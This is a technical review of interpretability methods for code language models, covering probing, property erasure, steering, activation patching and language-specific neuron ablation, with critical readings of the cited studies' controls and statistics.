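A probe on `return s` may fail to identify which assignment supplied the value even if the model represents data flow. Pimentel and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, as long as different inputs produce different hidden states, those states retain everything that the input determines, including its syntax and data flow. An encrypted copy of `total` contains its syntax tree in the same sense. The argument doesn't account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and it covers only the tokens that a hidden state has access to. Even with these limits, it implies that a failed probe is evidence only about how accessible the information is to that kind of probe, at that layer and position, with that amount of training data.

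Too little data or a software error can also produce a convincing null result. Troshin and Chirkova's test of correct and wrong contest solutions had only 934 programs, all for one problem. Their probe did about as well as word counts, but this is weak evidence that the models miss the difference, because a probe on hidden states with hundreds of dimensions may need many more examples to find something subtle. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe on a Mistral model that scored 0.534, where guessing gives 0.5, because the code had inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Correcting the error changed both the score and the choice of layer.

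The same caution applies to Anand and colleagues' conclusion that code models fail to encode relations between keywords and identifiers. They did not train a classifier, but that does not make a negative result more meaningful. To study distances in the syntax tree, they subtracted one hidden state from the other for each pair of tokens, then looked for clusters in the differences. Subtraction discards what the two vectors share, and many different pairs can give the same difference. If the clusters overlap, the information may have been lost in the subtraction, or it may be present in a form that clusters don't capture.

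A negative result is more informative if the same procedure is shown to work on another property. A researcher can first probe the same hidden states for a property they are sure to contain, such as the previous token, using the same number of examples and labels. A harder check is to train a small model that must represent the original property to perform its task, then see whether the probe finds it there. The researcher can then try other layers, larger probes and more data, and report whether accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. If a linear probe still fails but a large one succeeds, the property is present but hard to extract. If both fail, the researcher can conclude only that any information about the property is hard to extract with these methods. Testing whether the model itself can access that information requires changing the hidden states and observing the output.

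## Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds

Suppose a probe can recover the line's exact indentation from the hidden state of `return` in `total`. The model may need that information when it starts the next line, but the information doesn't help it choose `s` over `x`. One hidden state contributes to many later predictions, and a probe can't show which of them, if any, use the property it finds. Layers only add to the hidden state, so information from an early layer stays until a later one cancels it, even if nothing uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties incidentally, even ones their main task doesn't require.

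A probe can accurately detect information in the last layer that has no effect on the model's choice between two tokens. Ignoring rescaling, the score of `s` minus the score of `x` is d·h, where h is the last-layer hidden state of `return` and d is the output matrix's row for `s` minus its row for `x`. Suppose the probe finds indentation along p, a vector of length 1. Moving h by ε along p changes the score difference by ε(d·p), which is zero if p and d are at right angles. This calculation isn't enough for earlier layers, because the layers after them may turn a difference along p into one along d. A researcher therefore has to change the hidden state, run the remaining layers and measure the output.

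A probe can also read a property from a part of the hidden state that later layers don't use. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model encodes and uses the property. If a hidden state contains two copies of the type of `x` and later layers use only one, training may give most of the probe's weight to the unused copy.

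In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between probe and output in medical triage. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases and trained probes to pick out the 144 hazardous ones. The best probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%) in its written replies. The real gap is probably smaller. The keyword search used to classify the replies missed many valid warnings, and a better search raised the share flagged from 45% to 73%. Physicians also wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician wrote the case would rank about 83% of the pairs correctly.

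### Erasing a property

To erase a property that lies along p, one subtracts that part of the hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·p)p

The remaining layers then run on h′. If the output gets worse, it depended on something that the subtraction removed. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

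Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares INLP with two newer methods. For each label, mean projection removes the difference between that label's mean hidden state and the mean of all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the property. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each method erased grammatical relations, a property with 41 labels. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.12%.

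| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

The fall to 8.74% doesn't show that BERT depends on grammar, because removing random directions did even more damage. The standard version of BERT has hidden states of 768 numbers, so 779 projections leave very little information of any kind. LEACE gives a more credible result, a fall of 7.3 points compared with 0.4 for random directions. Mean projection gives a fall of 14.6 points for the same property, so the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much the model depends on grammar.

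Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also supplied the correct labels again after erasure, which should restore performance if the labels were what the model lacked. With LEACE, accuracy rose to 96.58%, above the original 94.12%, so the labels must have added information that the model had not computed itself. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence that performance had dropped because erasure removed the labels.

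Comparing the erasure with the removal of random directions cannot show whether the erasure also damaged information correlated with the property. Code inside a loop is usually indented further than code outside it, so erasing the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states removes some information about indentation as well as about the loop. If the model then writes a wrong line, the lost indentation information could be the cause. A researcher can reduce this problem by using matched programs, such as loop bodies and `if` bodies at the same depth, or can erase indentation alone and compare the damage. Some properties occur together so often in real code that only artificial programs can separate them.

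The result is also ambiguous if erasing a property doesn't change the model's output. The property may survive in a nonlinear form, or later layers may recover it from other tokens. Khorasani and colleagues check an intervention by measuring whether the target property changed as intended (completeness) and whether unrelated properties stayed the same (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

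### Steering along a direction

Instead of removing the component along p, one can add to it:

h′ = h + λp

If the output moves towards the property's new value, and moves more than it does for random directions of the same length, the later layers respond to p, and a push along p is enough to change the output. The model may still not rely on p in normal use. With a large enough λ, a push along almost any direction can disturb the output.

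Basu and colleagues steered Qwen along the difference between its mean hidden states for detected and missed hazards. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of the 65 correct detections, about the same as a random direction (7 corrected and 7 lost). At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and lost 4. The team ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength, but at a strength of 5 a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9. This suggests that the chosen direction has some effect beyond that of a random one.

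Basu and colleagues also adjusted 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. This changed no classifications, and neither did adjusting random features. They suggest that later layers compensated. A software error that kept the edit from reaching the model would give the same result, and they could have ruled that out by testing a deliberately destructive edit.

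Khorasani and colleagues work without a probe, shifting the hidden state in whichever direction most increases the score of one word, such as "are", over another, such as "is". This controls the output effectively, but it is a nearly circular test of whether the model represents grammatical number, because they choose the direction for its effect on those words.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

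Activation patching uses states the model itself produced. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares it to debugging, where a programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same breakpoint, copies a variable's value from one into the other, and lets the program continue. If the output changes to match the copied value, the variable controls the output.

Take two prompts that contain `total`, a call with the list `[3, 4]`, and a request for the result. One has `s = 0` and the answer 7. The other has `s = 1` and the answer 8. Call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, and let the score be the logit of `7` minus the logit of `8`. The researcher

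1. runs the clean prompt and saves the activations,
2. runs the corrupted prompt and records the score,
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with the saved one, and records the new score.

The usual measure is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score −2 and the patched score 1, recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean score completely. The measure is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they differ by 0.05, a patch that shifts the score by only 0.04 gives a recovery of 0.8.

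Patching can find only activations related to the difference between the prompts. Both of these prompts contain a loop, so patching between them can locate information about the starting value of `s` but not the information that `s = s + x` repeats. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends trying several kinds of corrupted prompt.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes patching as a test of sufficiency, but the direction of copying matters. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B:

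| The output requires | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | has no effect | breaks the output |
| either A or B | restores the output | has no effect |

Real models have parts that resemble the "either" case. When researchers disable an important attention head, another may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the replacement compensated for about 70% of the loss. A necessity test would then understate the disabled head's normal role.

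A high recovery in a late layer may also reflect computation in earlier layers, because an activation from layer 25 of the clean run already depends on layers 1 to 24. In the extreme case, copying the last token's hidden state after the last layer gives a recovery of exactly 1, regardless of how the model computes its output.

Patching may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. In the example, the last token's hidden state might indicate 7 while the tokens before it still contain `s = 1`. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that patching between similar prompts takes the model less far from normal than setting activations to zero. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the patched state is normal. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of metric and corruption can change the results, and they give tentative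 evidence that some corruptions cause abnormal behaviour. A useful check is to copy the activation at the same place from another program that has the same answer as the corrupted prompt. If that also shifts the score, part of the effect comes from the disturbance itself.

### Readable answers and usable answers

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a form of patching to measure when information becomes usable in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They generated 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six groups: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, conditions, function calls, loops, and unrolled loops, which write out every repetition as a separate line. They ran each program to get the correct answer, which was always a single digit. The prompt ended with a comment asking for the value of a variable, so that the next token had to be the answer. The study covers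 sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues applied two tests to the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. The first was a linear probe that classified the state as one of the ten digits or "none of these". In the second, they ran the model on the closing comment without the program, replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with the one from the full prompt, and let the remaining layers produce a digit. Since the program was absent, any information about the answer had to come from the copied state. The comment alone made the model favour `1`, so they subtracted the scores it gave without the copied state.

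An answer becomes readable at the first layer where the probe gets it right, and usable at the first layer where both tests get it right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, answers became usable an average of 10.7 layers after they became readable. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". Across the sixteen models, it took up 24% to 42% of the layers.

The average interval depends partly on how "readable" and "usable" are defined. A usable answer must also be readable, so the interval can never be negative, even though the probe succeeded no later than the model's own layers in only 74.2% of cases. A probe will also sometimes get the right digit by chance in an early layer. When the team required three correct layers in a row, the interval was still about 10 layers, but a quarter of the answers previously counted as usable no longer qualified.

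Deleting the program also makes the test demanding. A model may hold a partial answer at the last token and complete it by attending to the code again, which the test prevents. Among the 8,255 programs whose answers never became usable in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model still got 17.7% right, compared with 10% for random guessing. The 10.7 layers are best understood as the time until the last token's state is enough by itself.

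### Losing an answer or never reaching one

A model can give the wrong output for a program either because the answer never becomes usable or because it becomes usable and later layers replace it. The table shows how longer arithmetic and deeper function calls affect Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out the few programs whose answers the probe never found, and the figures marked "about" were calculated from rounded totals.

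| Programs | Usable and finally right | Usable but finally wrong | Never usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 2 steps | 42.6% | 25.4% | 32.0% |
| Arithmetic, 4 steps | 12.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| Function calls, depth 1 | 61.1% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Function calls, depth 3 | 2.5% | about 38% | about 60% |

Adding more arithmetic lowered the share of answers that became usable only from 68% to about 60%, and most of the additional failures were usable answers that the model then lost. Deeper calls halved that share, and the most common failure was never reaching a usable answer. But the contrast is less clear than Chen and colleagues suggest, because deeper calls made both failures more common. At depth 3, the model also lost nearly all of the answers that did become usable.

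To test whether the lost answers had been usable, the team took 50 failures per group and put the hidden state from the first usable layer back into the same run two layers later. Fully replacing the later state corrected 10.4% of the outputs. Rescaling the inserted state to the length of the one it replaced raised this to 31.5%, and a mixture of 30% earlier and 70% later state corrected 47.8%. The same information was much less effective when it arrived in a form that the receiving layer does not normally get, so a failed patch can easily hide a real effect.

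The mixture also made between 4% and 40% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the group. Finding out how much of the 47.8% comes from the answer itself would require mixing in states from programs with other answers.

When an answer never became usable, Chen and colleagues took the first state from which the probe could read it and inserted that state near the end of the network. This corrected 22% to 38% of the outputs and preserved 84% to 100% of the right answers in a comparison group. So for some programs, the probe had found information that could have helped, but the model did not carry it forward in a usable form.

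In 65 of 82 cases, the wrong digit overtook the right one in the last six layers. Removing only the part of the attention output that favoured the wrong digit, at the layer where this happened, corrected 13.4% of the outputs. The same edit to the feed-forward output corrected 15.9%, while removing a random direction from the attention output corrected none. Attention contributed more to the errors in the general Qwen2.5 models, and feed-forward parts contributed more in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

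### A loop and its unrolled twin

Here is a simplified pair of the kind that Chen and colleagues used:

```
m, n = 2, 5
for i in range(3):
    m, n = n, m + 1
```

```
m, n = 2, 5
m, n = n, m + 1
m, n = n, m + 1
m, n = n, m + 1
```

The loop and its unrolled version both leave `m` equal to 6. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B nevertheless did better on loops, where the answer became usable and stayed right in 35.5% of programs, compared with 28.0% of unrolled programs. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both versions, but it more often failed to become usable in the unrolled ones.

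The team examined 107 pairs with two variables, like this one. Support for the right digit was similar in both runs up to layer 21. After that it was higher in the loop run, and the gap peaked at 2.76 logits at layer 26. The feed-forward parts appeared to be responsible. To test this, the team selected 70 pairs in which the model got the unrolled version wrong, and copied activations from the loop run, which serves as the clean prompt, into the unrolled run. The score is the logit of the right digit.

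| Copied activation | Layers | Logit gap closed | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output, matching loop | 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, matching loop | 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, matching loop | 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, unrelated program | 26 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The 82.6% is good evidence that copying the feed-forward outputs of two late layers is enough to transfer most of the loop's advantage in the right digit's score. This locates where the model writes the advantage into the hidden state, but the cause may lie earlier, because the copied outputs depend on everything the loop run computed before layer 25. The experiment copies outputs only from the loop run into the unrolled run. Copying them the other way would test whether the loop's outputs are necessary for the advantage.

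Patching layer 26 alone closes 59.8% of the gap when the patch comes from the paired program, and 29.5% when it comes from an unrelated program with no matching computation. About half of the single-layer effect is therefore not specific to the pair. Patching both layers closes 82.6% of the gap, but we can't tell how much of that is specific without also patching both layers from an unrelated program.

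Only 13 of the 70 outputs (18.6%) became right, because closing most of the gap does not always give the right digit the highest logit. Suppose its logit is 10 in the unrolled run and 11 in the loop run, and a wrong digit has 12. Closing 82.6% of the gap raises the right digit to about 10.8, so the model still gives the wrong answer. The success rate is the better guide to whether this patch repairs the behaviour, and the patch usually doesn't. In some pairs the loop version may have been wrong too, so even a perfect transfer could not have helped.

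Averages of ratios can also mislead. The attention patch raised the right digit's logit by 0.17 and the unrelated patch by 0.21, yet the average percentages are 10.9% and 29.5%. Pairs with small gaps probably inflate the second percentage.

### When the text contradicts the code

A program's comments and names can suggest one behaviour while its code does another. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) used patching to trace how models handle such conflicts. The researchers wrote three versions of 45 short Python functions. In the first, the comments and names match the code. In the second, a small change to that text creates a conflict, such as "odd" in place of "even". In the third, the change is in the code, such as `1` in place of `0`. Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original, so every position in one version has a counterpart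 in the others.

Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs correctly for 73% to 89% of the consistent versions and 33% to 64% of the conflicting ones. Many of the errors matched the misleading text. The team kept a pair only if it misled at least one of the four models, so these figures do not show how often misleading comments cause errors in practice.

Abdelsalam and colleagues then copied hidden states between the consistent and conflicting versions, in both directions, one token and one layer at a time. They counted a site as relevant if recovery was at least 0.3. Their main analysis also required the two unpatched runs to differ by at least 0.1 logits, which guards against the small-denominator problem.

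| Position | Median layer of highest recovery | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed token | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Relevant tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The method almost guarantees the two values close to 1. Replacing the changed token's state in layer 2 is nearly the same as replacing the token in the prompt, and the last token's state in a late layer largely determines the output. The middle row is more informative. In one example, the comment wrongly said "odd" and the code compared a remainder with `0`. Information about this conflict could be recovered first at `odd`, then at `0`, and finally at the last token. This suggests that the model had combined the comment with its state for the part of the code the comment describes.

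Few tokens played this intermediate role, and half of the 720 patching runs had at most one. The median recovery of 0.52 probably overestimates recovery for such tokens in general, because the team excluded sites below 0.3 and used each token's best layer.

The models also wrote unit tests for the same functions, and conflicts lowered the share of correct assertions by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. For the patching experiment on this task, the team kept each generated assertion up to `==` and compared the two possible expected values. The same stages appeared, plus another at the assertion tokens the model had already written. Information about the conflict can therefore affect the next token through the model's own earlier output.

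### Readable early, influential later or never

The interval that Chen and colleagues measured also appears in tasks without code. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from a process whose hidden state changes at random and affects which symbol comes next. The best way to predict that symbol is to keep a "belief", a probability for each possible hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could recover this belief in layers 0 to 2, even for sequences where it depends on many past symbols.

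Dai and colleagues tried three patches to the current token's hidden state: replacing all of it, replacing only its main directions of variation, and making the smallest change that gave the probe a new reading. All three moved the prediction towards the new belief when applied at later layers, but none did at the early layers. The failure of the whole-state patch is the most informative because a badly chosen direction cannot explain it. Later layers probably attended to the earlier symbols, which the patch had not changed, and recomputed the original belief.

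A probe could easily read a simpler statistic, the probability of each next symbol given only the last one, in two kinds of sequence. Patching this statistic had a strong effect when the last symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, but almost none when the model needed a longer history. Whether a model uses the information a probe finds can therefore depend on the input, so a test on simple programs may not carry over to harder ones.

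In OLMo-2-1B, which is weaker on this task, a probe could read the belief, but patching failed even when it copied the whole state from another sequence. The measure compares the patched output with the prediction that the belief implies, not with the model's own prediction for the other sequence. Copying the whole state after the last layer must reproduce the model's own prediction, so failure even there means that the model does not turn the belief into a good prediction in ordinary runs either.

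Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, claims a similar delay during training. The study tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from step 1,000 in every model. The models' answers improved much more slowly, and in the largest model they separated the right and wrong cases well only at the final checkpoint. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, moved the output the wrong way in four, and helped in one.

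There is good evidence that a property becomes readable before the model gives good answers, but not that representations become readable before they become causal. Steering never became reliably effective, so there is no later point to measure a delay to. For the two largest models, the test's noise also exceeded the largest effect anywhere in the study, so it could have missed a real effect. A property that is almost perfectly readable after 1,000 steps may just be visible in the prompt's tokens, and probing the starting vectors would show whether it is.

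### From single digits to real programs

Chen and colleagues restricted answers to one digit so that they could compare all layers and models on the same ten tokens. In a pilot with 200 two-digit answers, the tens digit again became readable before usable. The units digit depended on the tens digit that the model had just written, and a mistake in one disturbed the other. Real code normally has this dependence too, because a function may take hundreds of tokens and each token changes the input for the next.

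Patching is also difficult to apply to real code because it needs two definite answers to compare. A programmer can complete a function in many correct ways, and two versions of a repository rarely line up token by token. Abdelsalam and colleagues' treatment of unit tests suggests a partial solution, which is to keep everything the model has written up to one decisive token and compare two candidates there. One could do the same with `return s` and `return x` in matched functions. This would test individual decisions, but not the plan behind a whole code change. If a model writes out its reasoning, patching at the last token of the prompt would also miss any values recorded in that reasoning.

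These experiments also replace thousands of numbers at a time, either whole hidden states or the entire output of a feed-forward or attention part. To find which neurons within such a part matter, researchers have to score them individually and switch them off.

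## Finding and switching off neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons. Switching off each neuron in turn and rerunning a benchmark would take far too long, and most runs would probably show no measurable difference. Researchers therefore give every neuron a score that is quick to compute, then switch off the highest-scoring neurons together and measure what changes. Much of this work on code looks for neurons tied to one programming language, because examples are easy to collect and the expected result is clear. For example, switching off a model's Python neurons should make it worse at writing Python without affecting its Java.

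### How often a neuron fires in each language

The simpler of two common scores counts how often a neuron fires. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed it for human languages and called it language activation probability entropy (LAPE). A neuron fires on a token if its activation function gives a value above zero. Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fires. LAPE rescales these rates so that they sum to 1, then takes their entropy:

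qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

The entropy is 0 if the neuron fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. For five languages, the maximum is log 5 ≈ 1.61. The firing rates below are invented.

| Neuron | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
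| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.09 |

A and C have the same entropy, although C rarely fires. Tang and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. A neuron must be among the 1% with the lowest entropy, and its firing rate in at least one language must be above the 95th percentile of all rates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron can then count as specific to several languages, since it is assigned to every language in which it passes the second threshold. D, for example, could be both a "C++ neuron" and a "Java neuron".

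Much of the result depends on the thresholds. A rule that keeps the lowest 1% will return 1% of the neurons in any network, even one in which no neuron favours a language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies this cut-off from 1% to 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an activity threshold of 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. LAPE would discard a neuron that fires only on Python's `def`, even though it is language-specific, because `def` is a small share of the tokens.

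The method works fairly well for human languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, zeroing the French neurons lowered GPT-4's average grade for the model's French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 out of 10, while zeroing random neurons left it nearly unchanged at 4.22. Zeroing the French neurons also lowered the Spanish grade from 3.51 to 2.29, so they clearly mattered for Spanish too.

Programming languages overlap more than French and Spanish do. All five languages in the table use `for`, `if`, `return` and `=`, and programmers choose similar variable names in all of them. A neuron that fires on `for` does so at similar rates in all five, so its entropy is close to the maximum and LAPE does not classify it as language-specific. But if the vector it adds to the hidden state raises the score of `in`, which follows the loop variable in Python, switching the neuron off would harm the model's Python loops much more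 than its Java loops. LAPE can also make the opposite error by selecting a neuron that fires mostly in Python but has no effect on the output.

When Yin and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of zeroing neurons did not match the neurons' language labels. Zeroing the "Java" neurons raised the model's Java score on HumanEval-X from 49.39 to 51.51, and zeroing the "JavaScript" neurons raised its JavaScript score from 40.85 to 47.06. Zeroing the "Python" neurons lowered the Python score by 3.6 points and the JavaScript score by 14.9.

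This may not have been a fair test of LAPE. The percentages in the study imply that the team ranked about 1.37 million units, three times the number of feed-forward neurons. Most of the extra units are presumably outputs of attention and of matrices with no activation function after them, for which being above zero has no special meaning. Also, with three samples per problem, every pass@3 score should be a multiple of 1/164, but most of the scores after LAPE ablation are not, so the team may have calculated them differently.

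### Activation times gradient

Yin and colleagues propose a score that includes a neuron's effect, the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score. It is a form of gradient-based attribution. For a program with tokens x₁ to x_T, the model's loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The gradient ∂loss/∂a says how fast the loss changes as the activation a changes. Switching the neuron off changes its activation by −a, so the loss should change by about −a · ∂loss/∂a. For example, if a is 2 and the gradient is −0.03, switching the neuron off should raise the loss by about 0.06. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once, which makes the estimate cheap. The PLS score of a neuron for one language is the average, over programs in that language, of

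|a| · |∂loss/∂a|

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. If the gradient in the example were +0.03, switching the neuron off would improve the model's predictions, but the score would be the same.

The estimate also assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to a = 0. This assumption can fail badly when two neurons do the same job. Either can compensate for the other, so both can have small gradients and low scores, even if removing both would ruin the output.

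To choose the neurons for each language, Yin and colleagues first discard those with low scores in every language. They count a remaining neuron as specific to its highest-scoring language only if that score is at least 1.5 times its second highest. They then rank these neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1%.

The 1.5 rule is lenient. A neuron with a score of 0.09 for Python and 0.06 for JavaScript passes as a Python neuron, although its estimated effect on JavaScript is two thirds as large. The rule also compares raw scores, so a language that produces larger activations or gradients will get more neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,656 neurons qualified for Python and 315 for Go, an imbalance that Yin and colleagues attribute to this difference in scale. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, longer programs could also give a language more neurons. Dividing each score by the average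 for its language before applying the rule would largely remove the problem.

PLS differs from LAPE mainly in that it depends on what happens to the model's predictions. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) similarly compares two rankings of units in attention heads. One ranks units by how well their activation predicts the type of question, and the other by how much the probability of the right answer falls when the unit is off. The two rankings can differ. PLS is closer to the second, but it is still an estimate, and checking it requires switching the neurons off.

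### Reading the ablation table

Yin and colleagues set the activations of each selected group to zero while the model wrote programs for HumanEval-X. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of random neurons. These are the pass@3 scores, in percent, for four of the five groups in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Neurons set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.56 | 49.39 | 46.34 | 34.76 | 40.85 |
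| 2,290 for C++ | 6.71 | 31.71 | 48.17 | 25.00 | 31.10 |
| 2,290 random | 31.10 | 42.07 | 36.59 | 24.39 | 25.00 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.29 | 27.44 | 45.12 | 35.32 | 45.73 |
| 1,008 random | 35.98 | 51.22 | 45.73 | 27.44 | 36.59 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.26 | 36.58 | 7.93 | 26.83 | 9.15 |
| 4,656 random | 36.59 | 40.24 | 37.80 | 31.10 | 37.20 |
| 315 for Go | 38.41 | 49.39 | 44.51 | 4.27 | 43.90 |
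| 315 random | 42.68 | 53.66 | 48.17 | 32.93 | 42.68 |

Zeroing the C++ neurons lowers the C++ score from 47.56 to 6.71, a loss of 40.9 points. Zeroing 2,290 random neurons lowers it to 31.10, so removing any group of that size may account for 16.5 of those points. The remaining 24.4 points depend on which neurons the team chose. The same subtraction for the other languages shows whether this effect is specific to C++. The next table gives the score with random neurons off minus the score with the chosen neurons off. A positive number means that zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the score more.

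| Chosen neurons | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 24.4 | 10.4 | −11.6 | −0.6 | −6.1 |
| Java | −7.3 | 23.8 | 0.6 | −7.9 | −9.1 |
| Python | 7.3 | 3.7 | 29.9 | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| Go | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 28.7 | −1.2 |

If each group of neurons were specific to its language, the table would have large numbers on the diagonal and values close to zero everywhere else. The Go group comes closest to this pattern. Switching off its 315 neurons, about one in 4,000 of the units, lowers the Go score from 34.76 to 4.27 and leaves the Java score unchanged. LAPE's Go group was four times as large, but switching it off lowered the Go score by less than a point.

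Switching off the "Python" group damages JavaScript almost as much as Python, lowering the JavaScript score from 40.85 to 9.15. "Python and JavaScript neurons" would be a more accurate name, and the lenient 1.5 rule may explain how these neurons qualified. By contrast, Yin and colleagues report that removing the JavaScript neurons improved the model's Python.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zeroing 9,400 Python neurons barely changed the JavaScript score, which fell from 98.17 to 96.95. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two models encode these languages in fundamentally different ways. But zeroing a random group of the same size did more damage to JavaScript, lowering its score to 82.32. It also lowered the Python score from 76.83 to 54.88, two thirds of the drop seen when the Python neurons were zeroed, which left the score at 43.90. Qwen's JavaScript baseline is also about 19 points above its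 score in any other language on the same problems. One would want to rule out a faulty test setup or contamination before interpreting the JavaScript results.

### Why one random group is not enough

With 164 problems per language, a score p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/164), which is 3.9 percentage points at 47.56%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the runs are independent. These runs share the same problems, which should reduce the error somewhat, but a change of 4 or 5 points, such as Java's rise from 49.39% to 53.66% with 315 random neurons switched off, is still weak evidence of a real effect. The fall in C++ to 6.71% is far too large to be sampling error.

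The random groups have a more serious problem. Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the JavaScript score to 25.00, but removing 4,656 lowered it only to 37.20, when removing twice as many should do more damage. The gap of 12.2 points is more than twice its standard error of about 5 points, so the result probably depends on which neurons the team drew. A few neurons with very large activations could cause this if only one draw included them.

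With one random group, there is no way to know whether it was typical. Suppose that a researcher draws K random groups and b of them do at least as much damage as the chosen group. The chance of a result this extreme, if the chosen group were just another random draw, is

p = (b + 1) / (K + 1)

The lowest possible p is 0.5 with one random group, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. Each group requires 5 × 164 × 3 = 2,460 programs, which is manageable for a model of this size. It takes less compute to measure the loss on existing programs for a hundred random groups, then run the benchmark for only some of them.

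Pooling the study's five random groups, which had up to 4,656 neurons each, gives a rough check. The lowest scores after switching off any of these groups were 31.10 for C++ and 24.39 for Go. The chosen groups lowered the scores much further, to 6.71 and 4.27. The JavaScript result is less secure. Switching off the 1,148 neurons chosen for JavaScript lowered its score to 23.17, while a random group of the same size left it at 40.24, but the larger random group lowered it to 25.00, nearly as far as the chosen neurons did.

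Even a hundred random groups would be too weak a control if most of their neurons were nearly inactive. PLS favours large activations because the activation is a factor in the score, and zeroing a large activation disturbs the hidden state more than zeroing a small one. A fair control group should have the same number of units from each layer and module as the chosen group, with activations of similar size. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero would also reduce the disturbance. Comparing languages gives some protection against this problem, since a general disturbance should harm every language. This is another reason the Go result is the most convincing.

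### A failed test does not say what the model lost

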